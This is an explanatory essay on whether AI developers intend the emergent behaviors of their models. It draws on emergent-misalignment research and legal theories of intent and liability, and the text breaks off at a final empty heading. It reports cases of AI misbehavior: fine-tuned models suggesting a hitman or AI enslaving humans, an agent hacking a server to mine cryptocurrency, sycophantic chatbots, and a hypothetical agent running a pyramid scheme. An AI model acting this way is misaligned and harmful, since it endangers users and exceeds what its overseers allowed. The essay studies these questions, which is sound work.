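# Whether AI developers intend the emergent behaviors of the models they train

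## How a trained behavior appears and what the law means by intent

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, shape a model's behavior through training rather than by programming each step. Training sometimes produces an emergent behavior, meaning one that the developer (the company that trains the model) did not specify or expect. A developer that discovers such a behavior can remove it, or it can go on training, releasing or running the model with the behavior still there. Whether a developer that keeps the behavior also intends it is a question of attribution, the legal and moral rules for assigning an act or a state of mind to a particular person or company. This matters because both law and ordinary morality usually judge intended harm more harshly than accidental harm.

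### How training shapes a model

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers first tune these numbers by having the model predict enormous amounts of existing text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text in almost any voice, helpful or not. Developers then train the base model further to turn it into an assistant.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a faulty update to ChatGPT, describes that further training. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them, and adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called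 the reward signal, combines several measures with different weights: whether the answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it follows the developer's written rules, and whether users like it.

The weights a developer gives its measures can matter as much as the measures themselves. Suppose a developer scores answers for accuracy and for how much users like them, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A blunt, correct answer that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for liking gets 0.82 in total. A flattering answer that scores 0.7 and 0.9 gets 0.74, so training favors bluntness. If the developer changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the blunt answer gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.78, so training now favors flattery even though nobody has written an instruction to flatter anyone.

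That is one way unspecified behavior can appear. The reward signal is a proxy for what the developer wants, and the model learns whatever scores well. Unspecified behavior can also come from generalization. The model uses the same numbers for every task, so an adjustment that improves its answers to one kind of prompt can change its answers to quite different ones. The training examples specify what the model should do only in the cases they cover. *The Phantom Agent*, a law article by Gervais and Nay on AI and intent, borrows a comparison from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that developers grow these systems more than they build them.

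### The insecure-code experiment

The standard demonstration of unplanned generalization is *Training large language models on narrow tasks...* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper that extends work the team first released in February 2025. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. The requests did not mention security, and each answer consisted only of code with a security vulnerability that no comment pointed out.

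The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as the team expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which the team did not expect. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, rated by another language model, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human values, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

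Three comparisons narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not turn harmful in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. In the most telling comparison, the team kept the insecure code but had the user openly ask for it, for example for teaching, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up on the intent the examples imply as well as their content.

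OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reported the same effect under reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect information or vulnerable code. The company also traced the effect in GPT-4o to a pattern of internal activity that is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters, and called it a "misaligned persona". Artificially strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. Training the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code brought misalignment back to 0%. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such rapid recovery. The team reproduced the misalignment in a different model, using financial advice instead of code, but most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they made the good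 answers about as long as the bad ones.

Researchers still disagree about why training on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, partly support the persona account. Boosting a single internal feature made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and they traced such features to web texts about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written texts did not reliably cause the effect, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. In their tests, moving the same content from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. *Follow the Gradient* (2026)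 reports another explanation from earlier work, that behaving badly in general is an easier and more stable solution for training to find than behaving badly on only one task.

The experiment only partly represents what happens at a company. The researchers chose bad data on purpose, and they warn that their test questions may not predict harm in practical use. A developer's ordinary emergent behaviors are likely to be milder and to come from data that looked fine. The experiment still shows that a model's behavior can differ from what it was taught, since the researchers knew exactly what was in the data and were surprised by the result.

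### When a developer finds out

The earliest chance to notice a behavior comes during training, when staff can test partly trained versions of a model. Betley and colleagues tested an open model every ten steps and found that the versions trained on insecure code began to diverge from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps.

OpenAI says it formally tests a model before release using fixed sets of questions, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and trials in which a small number of users get the new version. For its most capable models, it adds red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Test results do not always carry much weight in the decision to release. As of May 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to block a launch.

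After the release, users complain, rate answers and write to customer support, and the developer can run automated monitors over the model's activity. Nobody knows what a monitor has flagged until someone reads the alarm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check, among other things, whether staff review the alarms and pass them on to the right people.

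A trained behavior can be unanticipated, known, or left in place, and these descriptions are easy to confuse. A behavior is unanticipated if the developer did not expect it before it appeared, and known if the developer has since found out about it. It is left in place if the developer, after learning of it, continues to train, release or run the model without removing it. One behavior can fit all three descriptions in turn, so evidence that nobody expected it in January does not show whether the developer knew of it in June.

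A behavior that a developer did not anticipate may still have been foreseeable. Li and colleagues found that they could predict, before any fine-tuning, which questions would draw harmful answers. Questions that lay closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation later drew worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the training data could be used to predict if a given failure would increase. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, leading models that read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system that combined a closer reading of the data with past failure rates reached 0.80. Because that is well above chance but far from perfect, a developer can fairly say that it did not foresee a particular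 behavior, but it will find it harder to claim that the behavior was unforeseeable.

A developer's knowledge of a model's behavior can also be partial. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and scored eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which bad behaviors they showed. A developer that has only the overall rate knows that its model misbehaves but doesn't know which kinds of bad behavior are involved.

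### Four levels of fault

US criminal law has a standard vocabulary for what a person knew and wanted. It comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that state legislatures can adopt in whole or in part. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts 25 states whose provisions on fault show its influence. The code distinguishes four levels, here with a chatbot that tells users their false beliefs are true:

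| Level | What the code requires for a harmful result | The chatbot's developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Trains the chatbot to affirm false beliefs because flattered users keep paying |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wants only a popular product, but knows that the chatbot will affirm false beliefs |
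| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sees warning signs of a serious problem and releases without looking further |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | Never runs the test that any careful developer would run |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Proof of a higher level, such as purpose, also satisfies a law that requires only a lower one, such as knowledge. When a law specifies no level, recklessness is enough. The code uses "intentionally" only for purpose, so a developer that knows what its chatbot will do, but would rather it did not, acts knowingly but not intentionally.

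Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, defines intent more broadly. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law reprinted in a CALI casebook, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. The same release, with the same memo on file, could therefore be intentional in a civil suit but merely knowing in a prosecution. Philosophers and English lawyers call this disputed case oblique intent.

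Courts cannot observe a person's mind directly to see which level of intent applies. Gervais and Nay point out that judges and juries infer intent from conduct and circumstances, and that a person who signs a contract as a joke can still be bound by it. They conclude that legal intent has always been more a tool for allocating responsibility than a description of anyone's mental state. If they are right, a company's lack of a mind is not enough to show that it lacked intent.

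### From the employee to the company

A company ordinarily becomes liable for a person's fault under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), which makes employers responsible for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. Courts look at the kind of work the employee was hired to do and often at the employee's motive. The rule can cover even willful and criminal acts, according to Justia's *CACI No. 3701. Tort Liability Asserted Against Principal*, a page of California's jury instructions.

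Criminal courts adopted the rule from tort law. Under the test described in Dervan's *Corporate Criminal Liability, Moral Culpability, and the Yates Memo* (2020), the employee must act within the scope of his or her duties and intend, at least in part, to benefit the company. A salesman who bribes a buyer to win the firm a contract meets both conditions. Federal law generally applies the rule regardless of the employee's seniority, while some states count only the acts of directors or senior managers (vLex, *Corporations, Directors, And Officers*).

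A language model is not an employee, so in its usual form the rule applies to the people who train, test and release the model. It attributes what an employee did and thought to the company. If no single employee knew all the relevant facts, there may be nothing to attribute, unless a court accepts the collective knowledge doctrine, which combines what different employees know.

An invented case shows the difficulty. A tester at a chatbot company knows that the chatbot affirms users' false beliefs in 2% of long conversations. An engineer knows that the next release keeps the same reward signal, so whatever the signal encouraged will probably persist. A support analyst knows that distressed users have the longest conversations. Nobody planned the behavior or wants it, and at first nobody knows all three facts. Then someone puts them together in a memo, and the company goes ahead with the release.

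If the 2% rate in the memo holds and conversations do not affect one another, the chance that 500 long conversations include no affirmed false belief is 0.98 to the power of 500, or about 1 in 24,000. Anyone who reads the memo can therefore be nearly sure that the model will affirm somebody's false belief, probably somebody in distress, without knowing who that person will be.

One answer is that no one at this company intends the behavior, because no one aimed at it, and that the release shows at most recklessness or knowledge. A second places the intent earlier, in the choice of data and reward signal, so the developer is responsible for what its design encourages whether or not it foresaw the particular result. A third is that the behavior starts as an accident and becomes intended once the company knows of it and keeps it.

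## The view that no one intends an emergent behavior

People who hold this view take intending a result to mean aiming at it. A company that trains a chatbot aims to make a product that people will find useful and pay for. If the chatbot also learns to affirm users' false beliefs, the company did not aim at that result and may be working hard to stop it.

Some emergent behaviors are of no use to the developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper on crimes that AI systems might organize, cites a case at the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers wrote that the prompts contained no request for this and that the task did not require it.

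Developers often train against the behavior at issue, which is good evidence that they do not want it. Krook notes that when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules, the developer can point to those rules to show that it did not intend the crime that followed. But a company can hardly train against a behavior it has not noticed or expected, so this training also suggests that the company knows about the behavior.

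A developer also cannot predict exactly what its model will write in a given conversation. And a large company divides the work among so many people that perhaps no single employee has the state of mind that a finding of intent requires. Writers on business ethics call this the problem of many hands.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosophical version of this argument is older than today's language models. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would cause harms that nobody could fairly be held responsible for.

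The argument starts from the premise that responsibility requires control: a person must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this condition well. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame.

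Matthias then describes how programmers lose control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect, explain and correct it, so its errors are the programmer's. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its maker has to test it to find out what it does. With reinforcement learning, as Matthias describes it, the machine keeps learning by trial and error while people use it. Its maker must allow some mistakes because the machine could not improve without them. By this stage the programmer has become a "creator of software organisms", and much of the control has passed to the machine and its surroundings.

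One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular delay. Matthias concludes that if responsibility requires control, holding the manufacturer responsible would be unjust. Society could avoid the problem by giving up such machines, but Matthias thinks it will not, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. This leaves a gap in responsibility for what the machines do.

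Matthias writes about responsibility, but the argument also applies to intent, since it is hard to intend what one cannot foresee. The argument fits language models less well than it fits the elevator. A language model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so its developer can test the same version that users will get. Developers can also read a little of what a network has learned, as OpenAI did when it found the "misaligned persona" pattern inside GPT-4o.

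### Speech certainty

In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) make a related argument about the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They argue that words count as a person's speech only if the person knows for certain which words they are saying as they say them. A speaker may choose words badly or be misunderstood, but still knows which words they said.

They illustrate the principle with three imaginary social networks. The programmer of MeatUp, who hates vegetables, writes a rule that blocks every post containing the word "eggplant". The programmer of PlumsUp wants only pictures of plums and writes a rule that publishes any picture that is at least 70% purple. The rule is right 78% of the time. The programmer of PlumGPT also wants only pictures of plums, but trains a model to recognize them, and the model is right 88% of the time.

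Austin and Levy count the feeds of MeatUp and PlumsUp as their programmers' speech, but not the feed of PlumGPT. When PlumsUp publishes a picture of an eggplant, its programmer can say exactly why, because she wrote the rule that let it through. PlumGPT's rules come from gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. Its programmer did not write those rules and cannot fully explain them. She knows the model is wrong 12% of the time, but she cannot know when or why it will be. Austin and Levy argue that if PlumGPT publishes a picture of a peach, it makes little sense to say she meant to express anything by it.

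The comparison also shows that the principle is a limited test of intent. PlumsUp makes more mistakes than PlumGPT, and its programmer, like PlumGPT's, does not know whether the next purple picture will show a plum. Austin and Levy even count the results of an unexpected bug as the programmer's speech, as long as the programmer wrote the code. Their test therefore depends much more on who wrote the rule than on what anyone expected to happen. It gives a good reason to deny that a developer wrote a particular sentence, but a weaker reason to deny that the developer intends a general tendency. Austin and Levy confine the principle to the First Amendment and say that it would change no other area of law.

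Other writers disagree about whether the First Amendment covers AI output, and why. Salib also argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, starting from the claim that when a system like ChatGPT produces text, "no one thereby communicates". Moses (2026), in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, would deny protection at the moment of generation on the simpler ground that the output is not human. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) takes the opposite side and criticizes a judge who was not persuaded that the words a language model strings together are speech.

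If a developer's uncertainty about its model's output means that the output is not the developer's speech, the developer loses a constitutional defense against regulation. A company that claims the output as its protected speech, but also says that no one at the company meant it, would need to explain how both can be true.

### Harms without a culpable author

If nobody intends an emergent behavior, there may be no one to blame for some of the serious harms it causes. Krook gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to do the physical work. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the hired workers may not know they are part of one. No court can convict the agent, because it is not a legal person. Chiappetta and Mahari call this an "attribution failure" in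 *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), but they also argue that developers choose how much goal-directed behavior to build into a system.

In *Generative AI and criminal law*, Panattoni (2025) separates malicious uses of AI, where someone sets out to commit a crime, from lawful uses that go wrong. Emergent behaviors can cause unintended harm, for example when a model falsely accuses a real person of a crime. Panattoni finds several obstacles to convicting anyone at the company that made the model. The company may not have foreseen the harm, it may have had no legal duty to prevent it, and many people and systems may have contributed to it. Panattoni describes the guilt of the person behind the AI as a "closed door" when the harm is unintended.

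Panattoni leaves open a future role for criminal law. Some scholars have suggested new offenses for developers who intentionally or recklessly fail to take required safety measures. A court could then convict a developer for the omission without proof that anyone intended what the model did. Panattoni worries that such offenses might discourage investment, and notes that nobody has yet settled what due care means for generative AI.

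Geltzer and Habenicht (2026), two lawyers at WilmerHale, reach a similar view of US law in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners. Most crimes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly or willfully, and they think the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from such a charge. They call the result a potential "accountability gap".

Earlier cases suggest how wide that gap might be. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a show. Indiana prosecutors did charge Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that Ford's executives had known about the flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

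Prosecutors may soon test these limits in a case involving a chatbot. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, according to Politico's *When AI advice enters a murder case* (2026). Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had given significant advice to the man suspected of a mass shooting at Florida State University, and that prosecutors would bring murder charges against a person who had done the same. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* (2026) reports that the federal Justice Department has instead directed its new task force at foreign state actors, criminal organizations and people or companies engaged in fraud. Most of these defendants would have unlawful aims of their own, so their cases are unlikely to settle who is responsible for a behavior that nobody planned.

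### Risky agents without intentions

One response is to stop making liability depend on an intention that may not exist. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) agree that AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. They worry that this could shield the users and makers of AI from liability they would face if a person did the same work. They propose treating an AI program as a risky agent acting for the people and companies behind it, and holding those people and companies to objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone intended.

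Courts already have two ways to assign liability without finding an actual intention. They can ascribe an intention, treating someone as if they had it, as US tort law does when a person knows that a result is substantially certain. They can also use a standard of conduct instead of intention, asking whether someone behaved as a reasonable person would. A careless driver is liable for an accident even if they sincerely believed they were driving safely.

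Ayres and Balkin would apply both methods to AI. Where a legal rule requires intent, courts would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people or company it acts for responsible for them. Where a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness of a person, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, such as the high level of care a financial adviser may owe a client, a company that uses AI for the job would have to meet the same standard.

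Defamation shows the difference this would make. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a politician's crimes, and it invents several. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would treat the model like a product with a defective design and ask whether its makers took reasonable care. That includes choosing the training data carefully, testing the model, filtering its output, warning users and updating the system when new problems appear.

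Ayres and Balkin also explain why the change would not threaten free speech. Courts require proof of actual malice because fear of an expensive lawsuit may keep people from saying things that are true and useful. A language model has no such fear and no political liberty to protect. This argument is less complete for the company behind the model, which may restrict useful answers for fear of a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin accept that the rules should not discourage useful innovation, and they think a standard of reasonable care is flexible enough to avoid this.

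The proposal closes much of the gap in compensation, because an injured person would no longer need to find someone who meant the harm. It does less about blame, because a test of reasonable care does not distinguish a negligent developer from a reckless or knowing one. Gervais and Nay keep the question of intent open by proposing factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. Krook would go further than a standard of care by making developers strictly liable, without proof of fault, for some harms to the public.

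The essay also gives less support than its title suggests to the view that no one intends an emergent behavior. Ayres and Balkin say that AI programs lack intentions, but they don't say this of the people behind the programs. They would treat it as actual malice if a user wrote a prompt to produce defamatory claims about a public figure, whether or not the claims were true. Their argument does not rule out intent by a developer who knows what a model does.

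### Knowing the pattern without predicting the output

The appeal to unpredictability rests on a confusion between knowing what a model will do in one case and knowing what it will do in many. The overall result can be predictable when no single case is, as with the 2% rate in the chatbot company's memo. Suppose that PlumGPT publishes 1,000 pictures, that each has a 12% chance of not showing a plum, and that the mistakes do not affect one another. The expected number of mistakes is 120. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically falls from 120, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.12 × 0.88, or about 10. The programmer can be about 95% sure that between 100 and 140 pictures will be wrong.

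Austin and Levy accept the underlying point, writing that a platform using such a model is certain to publish some of what it meant to keep out. They also consider treating all of the model's output as one continuous act, but answer that the programmer would still lack certainty about what the output contains. That is a fair answer to whether the programmer said something in particular, but it does not show that she is ignorant of the pattern.

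Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical knowledge doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility, because knowing, for example, that 97% of elevators work within 1% of their best performance doesn't rule out errors. The figure would not have helped the executive on the 34th floor, but the manufacturer could learn from it that some elevators will do worse, which matters when deciding whether to sell them. Matthias allows in another footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without a proper warning.

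In another of Matthias's examples, a program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers set it up to treat doubtful cells as cancerous, so that it rarely misses a cancer but wrongly alarms more healthy patients. They could not predict any single diagnosis, but they knew which kind of mistake would be more common, and they chose it. Matthias thinks that they did the best they could and that society accepted the remaining risk. That may well excuse them, but it does so by justifying their choice rather than by showing that they could not foresee the false alarms.

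Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* describes a proposal by a scholar named Diamantis to infer a company's culpable state of mind from patterns of injurious conduct. The article warns that such a pattern may be difficult to prove, since investigating a frontier AI system is complex and expensive.

### After the developer finds out

The argument from unpredictability is strongest before anyone has noticed the behavior. The developer in Krook's example escapes liability for the pyramid scheme because it did not foresee that the agent would break the law. If it had already seen the agent set up ten such schemes, it could not claim that the eleventh was unforeseen. In a summary of their essay, Ayres and Balkin write that the consequences a court presumes someone to intend depend on what that person knows. A court would therefore presume that a developer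 intends more consequences as it learns more about its model.

A developer's knowledge could matter in criminal law. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) describes legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's model, under which programmers might be liable if they knew that a crime was a natural and probable consequence of their program. The Just Security guide makes a similar point with a California case about two large dogs. Their owner, Marjorie Knoller, kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building despite repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. They eventually killed a neighbor. The California Supreme Court held that implied malice, which can support a murder conviction, requires only awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. Geltzer and Habenicht think a developer could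 face criminal charges if it ignored similarly specific and credible warnings about its model, although they consider the risk low at present.

Defenders of the view can reply that discovering a flaw doesn't make a developer want it. On this reply, the discovery changes what the developer knows, and perhaps how much blame it deserves, but not what it intends. Knoller knew that her dogs were dangerous, but prosecutors did not have to show that she wanted them to kill. A developer that learns that its chatbot affirms false beliefs may keep it running because it helps millions of other users, or because the available fix would make it worse at something else. The developer might still be glad if the behavior disappeared.

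In two prosecutions described in the same guide, courts and prosecutors took this difference seriously. The Justice Department charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from officials. It dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove that FedEx knew about the illegal drugs and intended their distribution. In the other case, five officers of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution ads, pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. Backpage employees had edited the ads and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules. Both cases concerned crimes by customers, where prosecutors had to prove a specific intent to help, so they apply only roughly to harms that come from a company's own model.

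The reply relies on the narrow sense of intent, in which foreseeing a result does not count as intending it. It is most convincing for a behavior that only causes the developer trouble, such as the cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's model, and less convincing when the behavior brings in money. A developer may not have wanted a flattering chatbot at first, but once it finds that flattery makes users stay longer, it has a reason to want one.

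## The view that design choices already contain the intent

People who hold this view find the intent behind an emergent behavior in the developer's earlier choices of goal, data and scoring, which led to the behavior even if nobody foresaw it. For example, if a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking and the chatbot starts to flatter them, they would find the intent in the company's decision to train it for that goal.

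Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, makes the fullest case for the view in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), published in the journal PNAS. He argues that every machine learning system begins with a goal that people chose, and that their intent can be traced from that goal to whatever the system produces. He has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

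### From the goal to the output

In machine learning, a person supplies data and a goal, and the computer works out the procedure that a programmer would ordinarily write. The goal takes the form of an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing. A reward signal is one example. Hilbert reviews the main kinds of machine learning and finds that people choose the objective in each. Even in "unsupervised" learning, which needs no labeled examples, a researcher has to decide what the system should optimize.

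Hilbert then follows these choices through five layers, numbered from 0 to 4:

| Layer | Who acts | What they decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Objective function | Investors and the developer | What the system optimizes |
| 1. Training and alignment | The developer | The data, the architecture and the feedback that shapes behavior |
| 2. Deployment | The company that offers the product, often not the developer | The audience, standing instructions, safeguards and warnings |
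| 3. Use | The user | What to ask for, including attempts at misuse |
| 4. Duty of care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for failures and correct them |

OpenAI trains its models and runs ChatGPT, so it acts at every layer except the user's. Hilbert lists only users and operators at the last layer of the table, but also expects companies to keep monitoring their systems and respond to new harms.

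Responsibility can shift between a model's developer and the company that offers a chatbot built on it. Suppose a user prompts a chatbot about a school shooting, then asks about the map of a particular high school and nearby gun stores. If the company has stopped the chatbot from remembering earlier messages and added no safeguards, Hilbert would hold the company more responsible and the model's developer less so.

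Hilbert applies this view to emergent behaviors too, arguing that they come from human goals interacting with a training environment, so the chain of intent weakens to varying degrees but is "never broken". This would still hold if developers had one model produce the reward signal for another, because people set the first model's task. Hilbert allows one exception, a system that replaced its own objective with goals nobody could trace to human input, and says that no such system exists.

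But people can act deliberately at every step without intending the result. Every step in building a bridge is deliberate, yet if the bridge collapses, the engineers did not intend the collapse. The choice of objective may also give very little information about later behavior. For example, the goal of predicting the next piece of text is compatible with almost anything a base model might write. Hilbert concedes part of this, writing that people rarely intend a harmful output. The five layers are more useful for identifying whose decisions a court should examine than for establishing what those people meant to happen.

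### Choosing the odds but not the roll

Hilbert uses dice to explain how intent weakens along the chain. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way knows what it will show, and so intends that result in the full sense, which the Model Penal Code calls "purpose". The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not any particular roll, so if a roll causes harm, they are at most reckless or negligent, depending on what they could foresee.

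Suppose the die does damage only when it shows the same number five times in a row. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is about right for one particular number, such as five sixes (1 in 7,776). Since any of the six numbers will do, the chance is actually 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. A customer who rolls the die five times will probably see no damage, but if 100,000 customers do so, about 77 of them will see damage. The maker cannot predict which ones, but can warn all of them, and Hilbert thinks a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility to the person who rolls.

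On this view, a large language model is like a die with an astronomical number of sides. The developer chooses the process that makes some answers more likely than others, but not the words of any answer. Hilbert concludes that the developer is responsible for the odds of an answer rather than its words. Austin and Levy conclude from the same unpredictability that the words are not the developer's speech.

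The comparison makes developers look better informed than they are. The maker of a fair die can calculate the odds before selling it, but a developer has to train the model and then measure how likely each behavior is, as the insecure-code experiment showed. This is more like carving a die from uneven wood and rolling it thousands of times to learn which numbers it favors.

Hilbert also has evidence that developers can greatly change the odds of unsafe behavior. KORA, a set of child-safety tests for AI models, includes a safety score for emotional grooming and manipulation. Grok 4 scored 0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 90%. Among OpenAI's models, the score rose from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77% for GPT-5.4. Hilbert concludes that unsafe behavior of this kind is a commercial choice and not a technical necessity. The scores suggest that developers can prevent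 most of it, but they don't show that the makers of low-scoring models wanted it. The fall to 77% could also be an unplanned effect of some other change.

For Hilbert, a company can be liable for an output nobody intended if deliberate decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk and the company chose to run the system anyway. With emergent behaviors, Hilbert would also ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. One example is a lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot told a teenager who had fallen in love with it to "come home" to it. The boy later killed himself. Nobody had given the chatbot the goal of encouraging suicide, but Hilbert points out that people had designed it for intimate conversation and released it to vulnerable users without adequate safeguards.

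### Means and side effects

Hilbert supports this step from a chosen goal to its results by quoting the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote that it is "nonsense to pretend that you do not intend" the means you take to your end. The line comes from an essay about killing in war. Someone who bombs a city's inhabitants to force a surrender cannot say that he intends only the surrender, because he plans to get it by killing them.

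Anscombe (1961) also says in *War and Murder* that people do not intend everything they foresee. If she went to prison rather than do something, she would know that she must lose her job, but no reasonable person would say that she lost it intentionally. Similarly, a doctor who gives a dying patient a painkiller, knowing it may well kill, is doing something very different from a doctor who gives the drug in order to kill.

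In a passage that the Mises Review quotes, Anscombe says that anyone who attacks enough military targets, however carefully, is certain to kill some innocent people, "but that is not murder". She also warned against taking this excuse too far. Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, doubts that the excuse works even for someone who bombs a munitions factory and claims only to foresee the civilian deaths. In this dispute over oblique intent, Anscombe's position is nearly the opposite of what Hilbert's quotation might suggest.

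Anscombe's sentence supports Hilbert's view only when the emergent behavior is a means to the developer's goal. For example, if a developer rewards a chatbot for long conversations and the chatbot gets them by flattering people, flattery is a means to that goal. But the flattery emerged in training, and the developer may not know about it. Anscombe was writing about the means that a person takes, and a developer can hardly take a means it doesn't know about.

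### One act under several descriptions

Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) gives a more general reason not to infer too much from a chosen goal. In one example, a man is moving his arm up and down. When asked why, he says he is pumping water, and when asked why he is doing that, he says he is refilling a house's water supply. These all describe one act, which is intentional under each description. If he is pumping because the water is poisoned and he wants the people in the house dead, he is also intentionally poisoning them.

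An act can be intentional under one true description and not under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* illustrates this with Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man but did not intentionally strike his father, although the man was his father and there was only one blow.

A developer that gives more weight to user ratings might say it does so to get answers people like, so that they keep subscribing. "Training the chatbot to affirm false beliefs" may be another true description of the same decision. If that description plays no part in the developer's reasons, the developer has not intentionally trained the chatbot to affirm false beliefs, in Anscombe's sense.

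The same design choice can be described in very different ways, as Hilbert's own example of a US health-care algorithm shows. Its designers used patients' past medical costs to estimate how much care they needed, so Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same access to extra care. Hilbert attributes this to the choice of measure, not to malice. The designers intentionally ranked patients by cost, and in doing so they unintentionally passed over sick Black patients.

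Developers can also welcome a behavior they did not intend. Hilbert mentions a program that Google DeepMind trained to score points in Atari games, which discovered on its own a strategy of boring a tunnel. The researchers intended the high score, but it would be odd to say they intended the tunnel, however pleased they were to see it.

Hilbert's framework can accommodate this objection. It would have courts ask under what description a party's conduct was intentional, whether that conduct caused a foreseeable harm, and how much responsibility the party should bear. However, a court that considers the first question carefully will often find that the developer intended the goal but not the behavior.

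### Intent as a legal tool

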